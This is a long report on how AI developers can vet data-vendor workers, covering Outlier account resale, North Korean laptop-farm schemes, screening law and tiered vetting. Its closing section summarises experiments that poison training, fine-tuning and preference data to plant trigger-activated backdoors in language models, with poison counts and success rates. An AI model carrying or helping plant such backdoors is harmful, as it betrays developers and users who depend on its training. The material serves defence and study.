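Outlier did not answer directly when AlgorithmWatch asked whether it could be certain that the people who had signed up were the ones doing the tasks. A spokesperson said that every contributor must verify their identity before starting work and that Outlier also uses behavioural signals and fraud detection. Some of these checks evidently work, since Outlier kept finding Mugo's accounts and he could not explain how. An American student in Germany who worked for Outlier had also noticed it banning many more people.

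Briefly's *AI training is booming* quotes a separate Business Insider investigation that also found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts. Meta, which owns Facebook and 49% of Scale, removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the journalists reported them. The number of groups is a poor guide to how many accounts are sold, since some sellers, like Rehan, may not have any. The same investigation cites internal documents showing that Scale had struggled with fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years.

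### What a check at sign-up leaves open

If a Canadian opens an account and lets somebody in Nairobi use it, the identity document is real and the face matches, but both belong to someone who isn't doing the work. Background screening would also examine the Canadian's record, which may be clean. Gig companies in other industries have the same problem. According to Fortune's *Black-market groups on Facebook are reportedly selling Uber and DoorDash accounts* (2025), people who bought these accounts used them to avoid background checks and driving licence requirements.

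The substitution also undermines the contracts. The worker in Nairobi has signed nothing with Scale, so neither Scale nor its customer can enforce a confidentiality agreement against him. Scale can pursue the account's owner, who has broken its rules but may not know the worker's real name. A flow-down clause doesn't help because it covers only subcontractors the vendor has knowingly hired.

The provenance record will be wrong as well. AlgorithmWatch reports that family members sometimes share one account, each working when they have time. If their work differs in quality, the vendor sees one erratic contributor, and if one of them passes a test, all their work appears to come from someone qualified. State-backed impostors, who also work under other people's identities, could use the same market.

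### Checks that continue after sign-up

Vendors can respond to account sales by repeating the identity check. Prolific verifies participants when they join and periodically afterwards with a short face scan, which they must complete within a strict time limit. Handshake AI's policy, *Identity verification and account authenticity*, applies to everyone who works on its projects.

Someone who buys an account outright will fail a face scan unless the seller comes back to help. An owner who rents out an account can take the scan and then hand the account back to the renter, though the time limit makes this harder if the owner is asleep or at another job. But Prolific runs the scans only outside studies, so a pass shows only that the owner was available at that moment, not who completes the next study. An unannounced scan during a task would be stronger evidence, but it would interrupt the work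 and annoy honest workers.

On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, partly over Outlier's repeated identity checks. The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* reports that workers must send identity documents and a video of their face to Persona, a verification company. noyb calls the checks invasive, says Outlier repeats them without explanation, and alleges that they break European Union rules on biometric data. It also objects to tracking software that recorded keystrokes and mouse movements, among other things.

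Scale rejects the complaints. According to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company says it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud and protect confidential projects, and that workers know of its practices and consent to them. The regulators will probably take at least several months, according to taz's *Beschwerde von Datenschutz-NGOs*.

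The resale market for accounts gives Scale a serious reason to check people more than once, but it doesn't justify every method. Clubic's *L'américain Scale AI est accusé de surveiller les contractuels français* reports noyb's argument that Scale's system is disproportionate, partly because Persona can also collect location and credit data. Neither seems necessary to check that the same person is still doing the work, and Prolific runs repeat checks without asking for identity documents.

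EBIT, which runs a help page for Outlier workers, tells them that neither it nor Outlier collects their identity information, and that an outside company receives it only for verification. But Outlier's privacy policy allows identity data to be kept for up to two years after a worker last uses the service, according to Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026). A contract could reduce the number of face videos stored by limiting frequent checks to sensitive projects.

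On some projects, Outlier captures the worker's screen about once a minute, under terms that Centrum.cz dates to August 2026. These screenshots can reveal a worker copying answers from a chatbot, but they do not normally show who is using the computer.

A vendor can also restrict an account to a managed device, a computer that the vendor controls. Anyone who buys the account then needs the computer as well as the password, though the account holder can still let somebody else use the computer. Supplying computers to Outlier's more than 900,000 freelancers would be far too expensive, but the cost is easier to justify for a few hundred people who see an unreleased model.

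Offices provide stronger evidence of who is working. For *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) interviewed a woman who worked night shifts in Nairobi for Sama, an outsourcing company that supplied Meta. She checked in at the office with a biometric scan, so an impostor would have had to get past both the scanner and colleagues who knew her. But verified employees can still leak information. After a Swedish newspaper published an exposé about recordings from Meta's smart glasses, she says, the company started looking for people who might have leaked.

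Payment matching means sending money only to an account in the verified worker's name, and investigating when several workers use the same payment details. This makes it harder for someone who buys a worker's account to receive the earnings directly. It would also help expose a broker who collects money from dozens of accounts. It does little against the arrangement Tudor advertised, in which the account's owner still receives the pay and passes on a share.

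Limits on volume make an account less profitable to share, but Outlier has sometimes rewarded high volume instead. Thomas Le Bonniec of DiPLab, a research group in Paris, told Reuters that workers had described bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Someone who worked for 16 of those hours would have less than five minutes per task. That may be enough for simple tasks, but for longer ones the bonus favours accounts shared by several people.

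A limit on hours can protect workers too. Fairwork, a University of Oxford project that rates working conditions, gave Scale's Remotasks platform one point out of ten in 2023, for measures to stop people from working too many hours, according to the newsletter The Tynan Files. But a limit that is too low gives workers who need more income a reason to get a second account, and a limit on each account hardly affects a person who controls 40 of them.

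Finally, the developer can require a staffing list, by name or worker number, so that only people on the list may work on a project and the vendor must report every replacement. A list is useful when a team is small and stable, because managers can hold video calls with its members and notice a stranger. It is much less useful for a project that adds hundreds of people in a week. It also has to include subcontractors' staff, since Arends describes work passing through subsidiaries in India and the Philippines or through shell companies. Even a complete list has to be combined with repeated checks of who is doing the work, because listed workers may lend their accounts to others.

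### Pay gaps and lock-outs

These measures make borrowed accounts harder to use, but they do not change why people want them. AlgorithmWatch attributes much of the demand to pay, which varies by country. Scale confirms that its rates depend on location, skills and the details of the project.

Dias puts average pay for data work in Brazil at under $2 an hour. In 2024, recruiters for Outlier offered a journalist in New York between $21 and $40 an hour, according to Inc.'s *‘It’s a Scam.’ Accusations of Mass Non-Payment Grow Against Scale AI’s Subsidiary*. A worker who received 40% of the $21 rate would earn $8.40 an hour, more than four times the Brazilian average, and the account's owner would get the other $12.60 without doing any of the work.

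Account prices fit this explanation. The man in India asked Tudor for only $25, and AlgorithmWatch found little interest in Indian accounts because they pay so badly. Rehan first asked for $70 for a European account, then kept raising the price.

Workers also borrow accounts because they cannot get their own. Remotasks closed its business in Kenya in March 2024, leaving many people there who knew how to do the work. AlgorithmWatch suggests this is one reason all six people who spoke to Tudor about working on his account were Kenyan. Scale's memos about removing contributors from whole countries may have had a similar effect, because such a ban also removes honest workers, some of whom will look for a way back in. Something similar happens in delivery work, where undocumented migrants often rent couriers' accounts, according to a specialist who spoke to AlgorithmWatch. These migrants may work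 in the same city as the account's owner, so the pay gap between countries can't explain why they do it.

Unreliable treatment of workers may add to the demand for accounts, because a worker who fears losing an account, or the money in it, has a reason to keep a spare. SME's *Ak sa sťažujete, deaktivujú vás. Ako technologická spoločnosť vykorisťuje Filipíncov*, a Slovak translation of a 2023 Washington Post article, reports that 34 of 36 current and former Remotasks workers said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments. Scale said such problems were extremely rare.

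Workers who earn little from Outlier have less to lose by renting out their accounts than those who depend on it for most of their income. DiPLab interviewed 35 Outlier workers in Europe, and La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* reports that they earned €1,214 a month on average, with some making more than €4,000 and others barely €100.

The labour explanation is less convincing for the sellers. Felix claimed to prepare ten accounts a day and Mugo spoke of 40, far more than one person needs to earn a living. Rehan took money and delivered nothing. Even if pay were equal everywhere, people like them could sell accounts to applicants who had failed a check or lost their own. A pay gap also does not explain why spammers on the Google project submitted gibberish, since a skilled worker who only wanted a fair rate would do the tasks properly. Higher pay in poorer countries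 could make spam more attractive there, because each accepted task would earn more.

Nobody has measured how much of the trade each cause accounts for. The best test would compare the number of borrowed accounts before and after a vendor changed its pay or reopened a country, but no vendor has published such figures. The available evidence suggests that pay gaps and lock-outs make many workers willing to use borrowed accounts, and that organised sellers profit from connecting them with account owners. Better pay and access would probably reduce the sellers' business without ending it, and would have little effect on an attacker who wants the data rather than the wages.

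Pay and access are therefore still part of a vendor's security. On sensitive projects, a vendor could pay the same rate for the same task wherever the worker lives, since the wages are small compared with the value of knowing who is working. It could let verified workers in countries such as Kenya apply openly, starting with work that reveals little about a customer's plans. Banned workers should be able to appeal to a person, particularly since Scale's files listed some it had banned by mistake. A developer can also ask for pay rates and account closures by country, and require extra identity checks in high-paying countries, where accounts are worth the most to people who buy them.

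## North Korean remote workers and the limits of background checks

North Korea, which sanctions shut out of most foreign trade, has computer workers take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. The government keeps an estimated 85–90% of their earnings, according to Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026). These workers have passed interviews and background checks, in one case at a company that sells security training.

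### Borrowed names, paid helpers and redirected laptops

The FBI says most of the names and addresses that North Korean applicants give employers belong to other people. Some applicants invent an identity instead. Group-IB, a security company, found an archive of invented identities, one of which included a computer-generated California driver's licence. It also traced an account on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, whose owner claimed to live in Buenos Aires in October 2023. By May 2024, the owner claimed to be a Texan with a different name but much the same technical experience.

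A North Korean worker in China cannot collect a laptop in Ohio or show an American passport with his own photo, so the schemes rely on paid helpers in the target country. Helpers lend their social media accounts, verify fake identities and attend job interviews. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes interviews in which the helper appears on camera while the North Korean worker claims technical difficulties and moves the real discussion to a phone or chat. The FBI says recruiters look for helpers who are short of money.

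After hiring the worker, the company mails a laptop to the helper's home. The helper plugs it in and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad, so the worker appears to be logging in from an American house. A home with many such laptops is called a laptop farm. Some helpers attach a small device that relays the keyboard, video and mouse signals. According to Okta, which sells identity software, these devices are hard to detect because nobody has to install anything on the laptop.

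Okta also found helpers using AI services to improve CVs and rehearse interviews. Some of these services run a practice interview with an AI interviewer and give feedback on the candidate's answers, lighting and manner. An impostor can therefore practise for a data vendor's avatar interview as often as he likes.

### What prosecutors have found

In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people over a scheme that ran from 2019 to about July 2025. It reached more than 70 US employers and earned about $3 million, or roughly $43,000 per employer, which suggests that many of the jobs were short. Okta thinks even a few weeks' employment can be worthwhile for North Korea if its helpers automate enough of the work. In a separate operation, FBI agents went to more than 40 homes in Texas and seized about 187 laptops and remote-control devices.

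Earlier cases were of similar size or larger. Prosecutors allege that an Arizona laptop farm, exposed in May 2024, helped place more than 300 people. Asia News Network's *North Korean IT workers fraudulently landed jobs at over 100 American firms* reports that another group used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at over 100 companies, which cost the companies at least $3 million in legal fees, repairs and other expenses. In June 2025 the Justice Department reported seizing about 200 computers across 16 states. That November it announced guilty pleas from four Americans and a Ukrainian identity broker. In April 2026 two New Jersey men received sentences of nine and nearly eight years.

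These figures come from cases that investigators uncovered, and some employers may appear in more than one case. They don't measure the total number of North Korean remote workers.

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a North Korean worker at an AI data vendor. The employers in the October indictment were in health care, communications, cyber support, retail and manufacturing, but the announcement does not name them. A data vendor could also have hired such a worker without knowing it or without disclosing it.

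The fear is still reasonable. The FBI (2025) says these workers commonly gain access to companies through contract IT work, and data vendors hire remote contractors quickly and in large numbers. Group-IB found that someone connected to the accounts it traced had tried to buy verified accounts on Upwork, a freelancing site, in 2021. People also trade Outlier accounts. Help Net Security reports suspected North Korean workers in sales, marketing and healthcare, so the schemes no longer depend on programming jobs.

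A vendor's own engineering jobs are probably a more attractive target than its rating work, because they pay steadily and give access to far more, including the workers' identity documents. The FBI says some North Korean workers have copied sensitive personal data from employers and used it in their schemes. They could use identity documents stolen from a vendor to apply for more jobs under other people's names.

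### The hire that KnowBe4 made

In July 2024, the security training company KnowBe4 reported that it had mistakenly hired a North Korean worker as a software engineer for its internal AI team. Its staff had interviewed him on video four times and confirmed that he looked like the photograph on his application, which was a stock picture altered with AI. A background check found no problems because he was using the stolen identity of a real American.

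KnowBe4 sent him a computer, and he began loading malicious software onto it as soon as it arrived. The company's security software raised an alarm at 9:55 pm on 15 July. When the security team contacted him, he said he was following a guide to fix a slow router. He then said he could not take a call and stopped replying. The team cut off the machine at about 10:20 pm. KnowBe4 says he took no data. Its new employees start with very limited access, so he could have reached little in that time.

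Most of this account comes only from KnowBe4, but a security company has little reason to invent such an embarrassing story. Monitoring and least privilege worked, but the measures that failed are the ones a customer is most likely to demand from a vendor.

### What an employer can ask

Background screening failed at KnowBe4 because it checked the record of the identity the applicant presented without establishing that the identity belonged to the applicant. The applicant used the stolen identity of a real person with a clean record, so the report may have been entirely accurate about that person.

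| What the employer wants to know | Usual check | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Is the identity real? | Compare the document and personal details with official or commercial records | A stolen identity passes, while an honest person with few records may fail |
| Is the applicant that person? | Compare the applicant's face with the document, by video or in person | A forged document or altered video may pass, and a paid helper can use their own identity and hand over the work later |
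| What is the person's record? | Search courts and sanctions lists, and contact employers and universities | A first-time offender has a clean record, and a common name can produce somebody else's conviction |
| Who might control the person? | Ask about contacts, travel, money and outside work | A trained agent can lie, while an honest person with family abroad may look suspicious |

Employers have to verify a worker's identity before searching for a criminal record, because the search is of little use until they know whose record to search for. A vendor that buys an expensive record search after a cheap identity check should have spent more of that money on verifying identity.

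Okta warns that companies are most vulnerable when different departments or agencies verify different stages of hiring, because a helper can then supply a document at one stage and sit in on an interview at another. It recommends rechecking the same identity from the application through the first day of work. Okta sells tools for this, but the advice fits the KnowBe4 case, in which interviewers compared the applicant's face with a photograph he had supplied.

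### The NIST identity levels

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines levels of identity checks in its Digital Identity Guidelines, SP 800-63, last revised in 2025. NIST wrote them for federal agencies' online services, but companies can use the same levels in private contracts.

At NIST's identity assurance level 1, the checking service obtains evidence of identity, validates the main details, such as name and date of birth, against reliable records, and takes some step to link them to the applicant. Level 2 requires stronger evidence and a more rigorous link. The applicant can still do all of this remotely, for instance by photographing a passport and taking a live face scan. NIST also permits methods without a face scan.

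Level 3, the highest, requires a trained agent to meet the applicant in person, on site, and the service to record at least one biometric, such as a fingerprint or a facial image. This makes stolen identities much harder to use. KnowBe4's applicant would have had to appear before the agent with a genuine-looking document showing his own face, or send somebody else. The FBI similarly advises employers to do as much hiring and onboarding as possible in person.

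However, even level 3 verifies identity only at enrolment. As with lent Outlier accounts, an American can pass honestly and then give a North Korean worker control of her laptop, unless the vendor later compares the biometric record with the person at the keyboard.

Level 3 would also be slow for large projects. A vendor that adds several hundred people in a week across a dozen countries cannot send an agent to each of them. It could use notaries or local offices, but then it would have to trust one more contractor to be honest.

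### Legal limits on screening

Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that buys a background report from a screening company must first tell the applicant in a separate document and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must give them a copy and a summary of their rights, so that they can correct errors. Federal Trade Commission staff have interpreted the Act as covering independent contractors, but some courts have limited it to employees, so a careful vendor gives contractors the notices too.

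These rules suit criminal records better than questions about foreign control. California's stricter Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act lets applicants request a copy of an outside investigator's report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* quotes Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, who told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate." Just Security suggests that the government could hold the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. This would protect sources, but an applicant whom the government had mistaken for someone else would have no way to find out.

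Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination by race and national origin, among other things, also limits how a vendor can use the results of a background check. If a rule against hiring people with convictions excludes one group much more than others, the employer must show that the rule is related to the job and necessary for the business. Courts have considered how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves. A recent conviction for selling stolen data is much more relevant to a job handling confidential prompts than a twenty-year-old drugs conviction is. In April 2025 the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop giving priority to cases based on such unequal effects, but individuals can still sue.

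A separate immigration law restricts discrimination by citizenship. Outside a few exceptions, such as jobs for which a law or government contract requires citizenship, an employer cannot prefer citizens to refugees or most recent permanent residents. It also cannot demand more or different documents from some workers when verifying their right to work. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle Justice Department claims that it had done this while trying to comply with export rules. Both laws mainly protect employees, and most raters are contractors. However, many vendors face disputes about that status, and an older civil rights law forbids race discrimination in contracts of any kind.

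In the European Union, Article 10 of the General Data Protection Regulation allows a company to process data about criminal convictions only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorises it. A worker's consent is not enough. The vendor therefore needs a legal basis in each country, and some countries permit checks only for particular jobs, such as work with children. If a contract requires a criminal record check for every worker, the vendor may be unable to comply lawfully for some of them.

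Face scans fall under separate rules on biometric data. EU law gives special protection to biometric data used to identify someone, and noyb's complaints against Scale rest partly on that protection. In Illinois, a company must give written notice and get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. It must also publish a deletion schedule and destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the company's last dealings with the person, whichever comes first. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A vendor that wants to repeat face checks during a project can keep the comparison data until the project ends, but needs a plan for deleting it afterwards.

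### Records that cannot be compared

No worldwide register of convictions exists, and even where the law permits a check, the result means different things in different countries. In the United States, private screening companies mostly search court records, many of them county by county, so they can miss a conviction in a place they didn't search. In Germany, the applicant requests a certificate from a federal register, and the standard certificate usually omits a first offender's small fine. In the Philippines, the national clearance system matches names, so an applicant with a common name may have to wait while officials rule out another person's case.

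Countries also differ in what they treat as a crime and how long a conviction stays on record. An applicant may have a conviction for taking part in a protest, or may come from a country that has never prosecuted data theft. Some workers have fled the state that holds their records and cannot safely ask for them. A clean certificate also offers no reassurance if the concern is that the government issuing it sent the applicant.

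Employment and education can be just as hard to confirm. A university may have closed or may answer only requests from the graduate, and the only contact for a small employer may be a phone number the applicant supplied. The vendor should find the employer's number itself, because a helper could answer the one the applicant gave.

A developer should not assume that a passed background check means the same thing for every worker. It can ask the vendor which sources it searched in each country, how far back they went and what it could not obtain. The vendor can provide this without sending the background reports themselves. Where records are missing, the vendor can offer the worker another way to qualify, such as an in-person identity check with references, or assign them less sensitive work.

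### The recorder at OpenAI

An employee with a verified identity can pose a greater risk than a remote rater with a false one, because the employee has more access. In October 2026, FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI, over an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. He has pleaded not guilty.

AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that, according to the criminal complaint, OpenAI found the recorder on 30 September in a USB port behind a television, concealed in toilet paper. Security footage showed Alfozan near the room about six times that month, though he was not authorized to enter it. OpenAI then added a camera, which the FBI says filmed him checking behind the television. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source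 code or customer data.

The former OpenAI engineer is charged with intercepting oral communications, not espionage, and faces up to five years in prison. In November prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. They later said they had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. A 23 November filing added that he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). His lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to that government.

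A judge released him on a $1 million bond on 24 November. The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that the court would consider the request on 3 December. His trial is due to begin on 20 January, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

Whatever the outcome, the case is a poor argument for more record checks. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reports that Alfozan's LinkedIn profile lists an earlier job at Meta, which a screener would normally count in an applicant's favour. Questions about foreign contacts might have revealed something, but such contacts are weak evidence on their own. Someone who studied on a government scholarship, or whose relatives work in a ministry, will have many of them for innocent reasons.

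*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports researchers' calls for AI companies to limit employees' access to sensitive information more tightly. If the complaint is right, Alfozan's permissions excluded him from the conference room but he could get in anyway, so the controls that mattered were the physical ones in the building. When deciding how closely to screen someone, a company should therefore consider what the person can physically reach as well as what the access list allows. Job status is a poor guide to either, since some contractors administer whole systems and some employees see nothing secret.

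### How widely to screen

A vendor has good reasons to screen every worker. Workers move between projects, and someone who joins to label street signs may be rating an unreleased model a month later. Group-IB points out that accounts attract less scrutiny once they have some history and reputation, so an attacker might do honest work on an easy project first. A vendor that pays a North Korean worker may also breach sanctions without knowing it, even if the task is trivial.

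Part of the argument against thorough background checks is that when impostors are rare, even a check with a small error rate flags many more honest applicants than impostors. As an example with invented rates, suppose 30,000 people apply to a vendor and 30 of them are impostors working for a state. A check that flags 80% of the impostors and 2% of the honest applicants would flag 24 impostors and about 600 honest people, or 25 honest people for every impostor. If the vendor rejects everyone flagged, it loses hundreds of legitimate workers and still misses six impostors.

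Wider screening will disproportionately exclude refugees, migrants, people with common names, and people from countries where records are poor. Some of them will borrow accounts instead, as locked-out workers already do on Outlier. Wider screening also creates more records that a breach like Mercor's can expose.

On a project with 300 raters, the same error rate would flag only about six honest people. Trained staff can interview all six, recheck their documents and let them explain. Thorough screening is therefore fairer and more useful for a small group with valuable access than for the whole labour pool.

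An article in Just Security proposes similarly graded checks for AI developers' own staff. Most would be checked only for immigration status and against government lists, while people who query unreleased models would also answer questions about foreign travel, contacts and business ties. The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. The article favours judging people by their contacts and conduct, and warns that excluding foreigners would damage the field, citing an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Some roles may still need an export licence, regardless of whether the person is trustworthy.

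Universal screening is easiest to justify for identity and sanctions checks, which are cheap and reveal little about a worker's past. It is much harder to justify for checks on criminal records and foreign contacts.

### Three roles, three levels of vetting

A developer could write this into a contract by setting requirements for each role. The following example covers a worker who labels public photographs, one who rates an unreleased model's answers, and an administrator of the vendor's platform.

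| Role | Identity | Record and outside ties | Limits on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-data labeller | NIST level 1, with a search for duplicate accounts | Sanctions lists only | Public material, no customer name |
| Rater of unreleased models | NIST level 2, with repeat face checks during work | Relevant qualifications and jobs, recent relevant convictions where lawful, and work for competitors | Small batches on a restricted device or remote desktop |
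| Vendor administrator | NIST level 3, in person, with a physical security key | Full work history, relevant convictions where lawful, and an interview about finances and foreign ties, repeated periodically | A second person's approval for exports and changes, with logs that the administrator cannot edit |

An impostor who labels public photographs can steal almost nothing, and the vendor should be testing everyone's labels anyway. The vendor still risks violating sanctions, but it can reduce that risk with information it already has. In a joint alert of July 2026, the FBI listed warning signs for online work platforms, such as a payment account in a different name, several accounts opened with one identity document, and several accounts used from the same internet address. Each sign is a reason to ask for a level 2 check, though none proves that a worker is an impostor, since relatives,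 for example, may share a connection.

Workers who rate unreleased models see confidential information, but only a little at a time. Repeat face checks address cases where a paid helper passes the first check and someone else then does the work. For ordinary raters, asking about other work is probably more useful than searching criminal records, because a rater may be working for a rival developer through another vendor that same week. A rater who compares poems doesn't need police certificates from three countries. If she moves to testing whether a model will help with cyberattacks, the vendor should screen her again because her access has changed.

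An administrator has powers over every customer's project. A vendor may have only a dozen administrators, so it can meet each of them, hand over the laptop in person and telephone former employers. The same checks should apply to an outside engineer who maintains the platform for a month. They would have made it much harder for the North Korean worker hired by KnowBe4 to get this job, but a helper using her own name might still pass, and so might an honest person who later got into debt. Requiring a second person to approve an administrator's actions is therefore more important than vetting the administrator.

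OpenAI's published supplier terms already include a screening clause, and a developer could attach a table like this one to a similar clause. The developer should then check the vendor's list of administrators against the accounts that hold administrator powers, since vendors often grant temporary access during an emergency and forget to remove it.

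## Experiments with poisoned training data

Vetting workers does not prevent false labels, so a developer also needs to know how many bad examples it takes to change a model. To find out, researchers poison training data, train a model on it and test the result. Most try to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

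The results depend partly on which stage of training the researchers poison. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text using a huge collection, mostly from the web. In fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of example requests and answers. In preference training, it learns from comparisons like the pairs of goldfish poems. Data vendors mainly supply data for the last two stages.

### Pretraining and the 250-document result

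The best-known experiments come from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text and varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller models. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

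The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. It worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text.

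The researchers found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They also found it in fine-tuning, where they taught Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. They needed about the same number of poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. A developer therefore can't assume that a vendor is harmless because it supplies only 1% of the fine-tuning data.

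Souly and colleagues note that they did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Their backdoors were simple, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as harmful actions by an AI agent, would need more poisoned data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model Souly and colleagues tested was much smaller than the leading ones, and that the result does not prove 250 documents could teach such a model to steal data.

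A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, partly answered whether poisoning survives later training. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for models of 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to train each one as an agent that types commands on a computer. They gave each agent 32 attempts at each request and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the attacker's command at least once. With the more effective of two triggers, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of requests for the largest agent and 13.1% for the smallest. With the other trigger, it succeeded on 10.5% for the largest. The agents almost never issued the command without a trigger, and they did as well on ordinary tests as agents trained on clean text.

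By the researchers' figures, 0.1% of the text is about half a million documents, far more than 250. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the less effective trigger worked on 1.4% of requests. They did not test the more effective trigger with that number. A pretraining backdoor can therefore survive clean later training, but nobody yet knows how few poisoned documents a reliable one would need.

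### Poisoned human feedback

The first result on poisoned preference data was less alarming. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a hostile rater who wanted a model to comply with any harmful request that contained a trigger. They falsified part of a public Anthropic dataset of comparisons and used it to train models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

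The reward model, which predicts the answer people would prefer, was easy to corrupt. Falsifying 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212, cut its accuracy at picking the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. But the main model stayed safe until the researchers falsified about 5%, or roughly 2,100 comparisons. An attack limited to one harmful topic succeeded with 3% falsified. Rando and Tramèr thought 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. They suggested that the training tolerates hostile labels because it already has to handle disagreement among honest raters.

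They also assumed that the same person wrote each request and ranked its answers, and that nobody checked for hostile labels. As they point out, a vendor could have one worker write the request and another rank the answers. This should cost little, and it would stop a single hostile worker from controlling both parts of an item.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes an attack by a rater who can change labels but not text as "arguably the most realistic scenario". It also finds that an attacker who carefully chooses which labels to change can produce the same reward model with fewer changes. Platforms should therefore not let raters choose which comparisons they judge.

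Later estimates of how much poisoned data an attack needs vary widely. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) mentions a 2024 study in which poisoning 1% of the data was enough in some cases. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that an attacker who adds new comparisons may need a large number of them.

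In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), even 10% poisoned data had a limited effect on the answers models wrote. The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the main model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. When given both answers to compare, their two models favoured the attacker's answer in 98.7% and 99.6% of cases. But when the models wrote their own answers to new requests, the attacker's intended behaviour appeared in only 30% and 7% of tests.

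These studies used different models, training methods and definitions of success, so they do not give a percentage of bad preference data that a contract could treat as safe.

### Fine-tuning examples and combined attacks

In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the data, but the number needed depends on the behaviour. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran 161 fine-tuning experiments on a 4-billion-parameter agent, trying to implant a backdoor that would make it take a hidden harmful action. Every attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples failed, even when they made up nearly half the data. Attempts with about 1,000 or more often succeeded.

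In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. They poisoned 90 of the 4,500 examples (2%) that teach a model to refuse such requests. The backdoor worked more than 90% of the time right after fine-tuning, but clean preference training then reduced its success rate to almost zero.

However, the backdoor came back when the researchers also poisoned the preference data. With DPO, the attack succeeded completely on their smallest model when they poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the comparisons. Poisoning only the fine-tuning data had no effect by the end of training, even at 4%, and poisoning only the preference data required 2% to succeed completely. In a version with a reward model, neither kind of poisoning worked alone, but the two together succeeded on the larger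 models.

A developer that buys fine-tuning examples from one vendor and comparisons from another could therefore find each delivery harmless when tested separately and still train a backdoor into the model. One attacker could supply both halves of the attack, since many workers register with more than one vendor.

Testing a single delivery of data on its own can also miss poisoning. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German when it saw a certain name. None of the examples contained a German word, and the model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German to 72% of requests with the name and to none of the requests without it.

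The researchers suggest that the model can connect the behaviour to the trigger because the clean examples lack the trigger. If every example contained it, the model couldn't learn that the trigger matters. They saw a smaller effect with examples of a model cheating on its tasks, where adding clean data raised the rate of harmful answers from 6.7% to 15.7% under one kind of instruction. A developer that trains a small model to check a new delivery should therefore mix in data from the rest of the project, and also check the delivery alone.

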